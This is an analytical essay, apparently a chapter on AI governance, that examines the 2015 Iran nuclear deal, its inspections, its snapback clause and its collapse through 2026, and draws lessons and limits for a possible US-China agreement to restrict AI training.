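Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power plants need 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Iran was using centrifuges to raise the percentage, a process called enrichment. It had also nearly finished a reactor at Arak that would have made plutonium, the other material for bombs. On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to shrink its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

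| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Arak reactor | Could have made plutonium for one or two bombs a year | Core filled with concrete, new design that makes far less plutonium | Life of the reactor |
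| Estimated time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb | Two to three months | At least a year | About 10 years |

The estimate in the last row comes from much the same division as the warning time for a forbidden training run:

time = enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

Enrichment work is measured in separative work units. The IAEA treats about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% as enough for one bomb, and making that from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges each did about 0.9 units a year, so together they would have needed about 14 months, or just under 12 if they started with the permitted stock of enriched uranium. If Iran already had enough uranium at 60%, the remaining work would take only about 60 units, which the same centrifuges could do in five days. Nearly all the work is in the early stages of enrichment,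 so a limit on centrifuges would have done little to delay a bomb without limits on the enrichment level and the size of the stock.

IAEA inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily, and their instruments measured enrichment there continuously. They also monitored the uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed to get its uranium and parts from secret sources. If inspectors wanted to see an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. If it failed, a commission of the seven countries and the European Union had seven days to decide what Iran must do, which took five votes, and Iran had three more days to comply. The Americans and Europeans held five votes, so they could decide without the other members' support.

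Iran had to make its main concessions before it received the main sanctions relief. It had already seen whether the other side would keep its promises under the interim deal, which released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments. By January 2016 Iran had shipped 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed about 13,000 centrifuges and filled the Arak core with concrete. On January 16 the IAEA confirmed these steps, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main oil and banking sanctions. Six Security Council resolutions lapsed the same day, though they could be restored through a "snapback" procedure. The US president only waived the American sanctions laws, and was to ask Congress to repeal them after eight years.

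### How negotiators made relief believable

Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* attributes the deal to the way negotiators eased Iran's fear that it would be punished even if it complied. President Barack Obama's team kept Iran's missiles and foreign policy out of the talks, so Iran could earn sanctions relief by meeting the nuclear demands alone. Iran also got the negotiators to separate sanctions that had been imposed on the same target for different reasons.

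Israel was not part of the negotiations and could have bombed Iran whatever Washington promised. Pauly finds that Iran started serious talks only after the credible threat of an Israeli attack had passed. This timing is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions.

Congress could also have blocked the deal. A May 2015 law gave it a fixed period to review the deal and pass a resolution against it, but Obama could veto that resolution. In September, opponents won 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to bring their resolution to a final vote, and the deal survived.

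Iran had less to lose from revealing its past because its opponents already knew much of it. Pauly shows this by comparing IAEA reports with Iranian documents that Israel later stole. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort towards a bomb until 2003, and closed the inquiry without a confession from Iran.

Other explanations have some merit. Obama and Iran's President Hassan Rouhani both wanted a deal, and sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Pauly also acknowledges that Iran cut back its weapons work in 2003 out of fear after the invasion of Iraq, even though nobody had tried to reassure it. But some of that work continued in secret. Assurance seems to explain why Iran went so much further in 2015.

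### What the inspectors could establish

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran's stock of heavy water, which reactors like the original Arak design need, did exceed the 130-tonne limit twice in 2016, but by less than a tonne each time, and Iran sent the excess abroad. On May 9, 2018, the day after the United States withdrew from the deal, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was still carrying out its nuclear commitments.

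Those findings are strong evidence about declared sites, but questions about undeclared sites took much longer to resolve. The IAEA found uranium traces at several places that Iran had never declared, one of which Israel had publicly identified, and spent years asking for an explanation. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board ruled that Iran's failures to cooperate over these places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, according to the text of a November 2026 IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

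The end of continuous monitoring also left a gap in the IAEA's records. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra access it had granted under the deal and kept the recordings from the agency's cameras. In June 2022 it removed cameras. The agency could no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran had built, and new cameras would not have shown what happened during the missing months.

### A promise that one president could end

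In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump did so on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions that Obama had waived.

Trump objected that the deal's nuclear limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and armed allies. Leaving those disputes out had made sanctions relief believable to Iran, but it also gave American opponents a reason to reject the deal. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo issued 12 demands that again tied the nuclear dispute to the other two. A broader deal in 2015 might have won over more Americans, but Iran would probably have refused it.

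Good inspections could not prevent Trump's withdrawal from the deal, because he did not leave over a violation that inspectors had found. Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade, but European companies feared American penalties and left. Iran then broke the limits in steps that it described as reversible. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, and was enriching to 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, which Biden had no legal way to give.

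By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

### Bombing inspected sites

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the finding of non-compliance and two days before another planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. American forces hit three of the sites on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

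The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that were known to be working. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said in October 2026 that Iran showed no sign of trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. This is some evidence that force can succeed where inspections fail.

But the strikes that did this damage also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Before the strikes, inspectors had measured the uranium enriched to 60% to a tenth of a kilogram. Since then they have been unable to verify any of it, although the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is at one site. Iran had also just declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and that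 the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely therefore depends on what happened to the uranium. The strikes clearly made inspections less attractive to Iran. Other governments can also see that nobody has attacked nuclear-armed North Korea.

### Snapback in practice

On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback process, which gave the Security Council 30 days to vote to keep the old UN sanctions lifted. On September 19 only four of the 15 members voted to do so. Six resolutions came back into force on September 27, including a demand that Iran stop all enrichment.

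The clause worked as designed, and Russia and China could not block it. The restored sanctions have been less effective as a penalty. By September 2025 Iran had been under renewed American sanctions for seven years and had just been bombed, so the UN sanctions added comparatively little. Russia and China do not recognise them. France, Germany, Britain and the United States call them a "clear, legal and operational reality" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), but must enforce them without the help of two of Iran's most important partners.

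Timing was part of the problem with snapback. It restored all the earlier UN sanctions at once, which made it too drastic a response to Iran's early breaches in 2019. The United States tried to trigger the clause in 2020, but most of the Security Council replied that Washington had lost the right by leaving the deal. The clause was due to expire on October 18, 2025, so the Europeans had to trigger it before then or lose the option. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides could not agree.

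Using the snapback clause also helped undo a modest success. On September 9, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. Iran had warned that snapback would end the agreement, and formally terminated it on November 20, the day the board passed another resolution against Iran.

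An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by restoring only the penalties matched to each breach, and by keeping the right to restore them in force as long as the limits.

### A second war and a short-lived memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites were among the places hit in the war that followed. France, Germany and Britain told the IAEA board that they had not taken part, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026). That did little to help them argue for inspectors' access, since their main partner in demanding it was one of the attackers.

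A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum between Iran and the United States on June 17, which Pakistan and Qatar mediated. The two countries promised not to start a war or military operation against each other, or threaten force, according to the transcript in *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026). The United States would begin lifting its naval blockade at once and allow oil exports. Iran would let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear programme as it was.

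The two governments left the hardest subjects for a final deal, which they gave themselves 60 days to negotiate. According to i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium at home, under IAEA supervision, unless the two sides agreed on another method. The United States would end all sanctions on a schedule and help arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction.

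A dispute over inspections began almost immediately. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi read the memorandum as requiring access, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Fighting resumed in July, with each side accusing the other of violations. The deadline passed on August 17 without a deal, as Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled* reported.

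The promise not to attack lasted only weeks. Neither side had deposited anything it would lose by breaking the promise, and no outside power had agreed to enforce it. The parties had set up working groups on monitoring and disputes, but these had barely started.

### Iran's charge against the IAEA

Iran cited the IAEA's failure to condemn the June 2025 strikes as a reason for suspending cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. In November 2026 it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to protect the confidentiality of its work.

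According to Tabnak's text of the report, Grossi replies that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the agency's own statute, and that nobody should ever attack such facilities. He adds that a state can never suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular strikes.

There is no public evidence that the attackers used inspectors' findings to choose their targets. The locations of Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow had been public for years, and Western intelligence services knew about Fordow before Iran told the IAEA. The charge of deliberate spying is unproven, though given Iraq's experience it is not absurd.

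Iran has a better argument, which does not depend on anyone being dishonest. In November 2025 the board, which includes the United States, asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's enriched uranium, including where Iran keeps it. If inspectors found the uranium and reported its location, they would be telling one of the governments that bombed Iran where it could strike next.

### The November 2026 board meeting

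In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any action (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). Iran's President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

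When the board met again in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that inspectors return without delay. They accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The four countries argued that Iran had promised in a binding treaty to accept inspections and could not choose when to comply. They also cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit to the bombed sites. Since February, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Israel National News.

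Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the fighting had ended, the threats had stopped and Iran had received "convincing guarantees" against further attacks, according to Vestnik Kavkaza. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The danger was real, since American aircraft had struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island two days before the Western statement.

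The Western governments have the stronger legal case, since the safeguards agreement makes no exception for a state under attack. Iran is more persuasive on incentives, although it also gains from keeping its enemies unsure about the uranium. Neither demand can end the standoff alone, because meeting either one would require the other side to give up its main protection first.

Grossi suggested "gradual, technical steps" that could rebuild confidence before a wider agreement, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Inspectors might, for example, weigh part of the uranium and tell governments the amount but not the location, while the United States and Israel promise not to attack that site. The board would have to change its request for locations, and after July Iran would want more than another promise.

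Iran's position then hardened. On November 29 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the strikes, JNS reported. In early December Trump said the United States no longer sought a deal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still thought a deal was possible, with limited enrichment in exchange for free passage through Hormuz, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*. On December 3 Vice President JD Vance met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, who were passing messages to Tehran. No major negotiations were under way, according to Anews' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026).

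### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Iran is not a major power. It had no nuclear weapons, and stronger states could punish it and were willing to accept the consequences. When the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran had no equally important benefit that it could immediately withhold in response. If the United States left an AI agreement with China, China could immediately resume training its largest models, and fear of that might keep the United States in the agreement. Both countries can also respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. The risk that anyone would bomb an inspected data centre in China or the United States is therefore probably lower than the Iranian case suggests, though the case may be a better guide to the risk of sabotage.

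The legal position differs too. Iran accepted inspections decades ago when it joined the NPT, so the IAEA's board could find it in breach. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted any such duty for AI, so an institution could not find either in breach.

Uranium is far easier to measure than a trained model, which a state can copy and hide. Inspectors returning after an 18-month gap could recount the chips at a data centre, but would struggle to establish which models the host had trained. The 24-day procedure for disputed sites would also be much too slow, because a forbidden training run could finish before the inspectors arrived, while uranium leaves traces that they can find years later.

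The 2015 limits also did little harm to Iran's industry. Its only nuclear power plant runs on Russian fuel, so it did not need a large enrichment programme to generate electricity. A cap on AI training would hurt some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China, so each government would want much more in return than Iran did.

The other large difference is that Iran's government owns its enrichment plants and could order them to stop, while Washington would first have to impose the limits on private AI laboratories, which could lobby against the agreement or challenge it in court. In the Iranian case, private firms caused trouble only over sanctions relief. After January 2016, many large European banks still refused Iranian business because they feared the remaining American sanctions and did not trust the next president to keep the others lifted.
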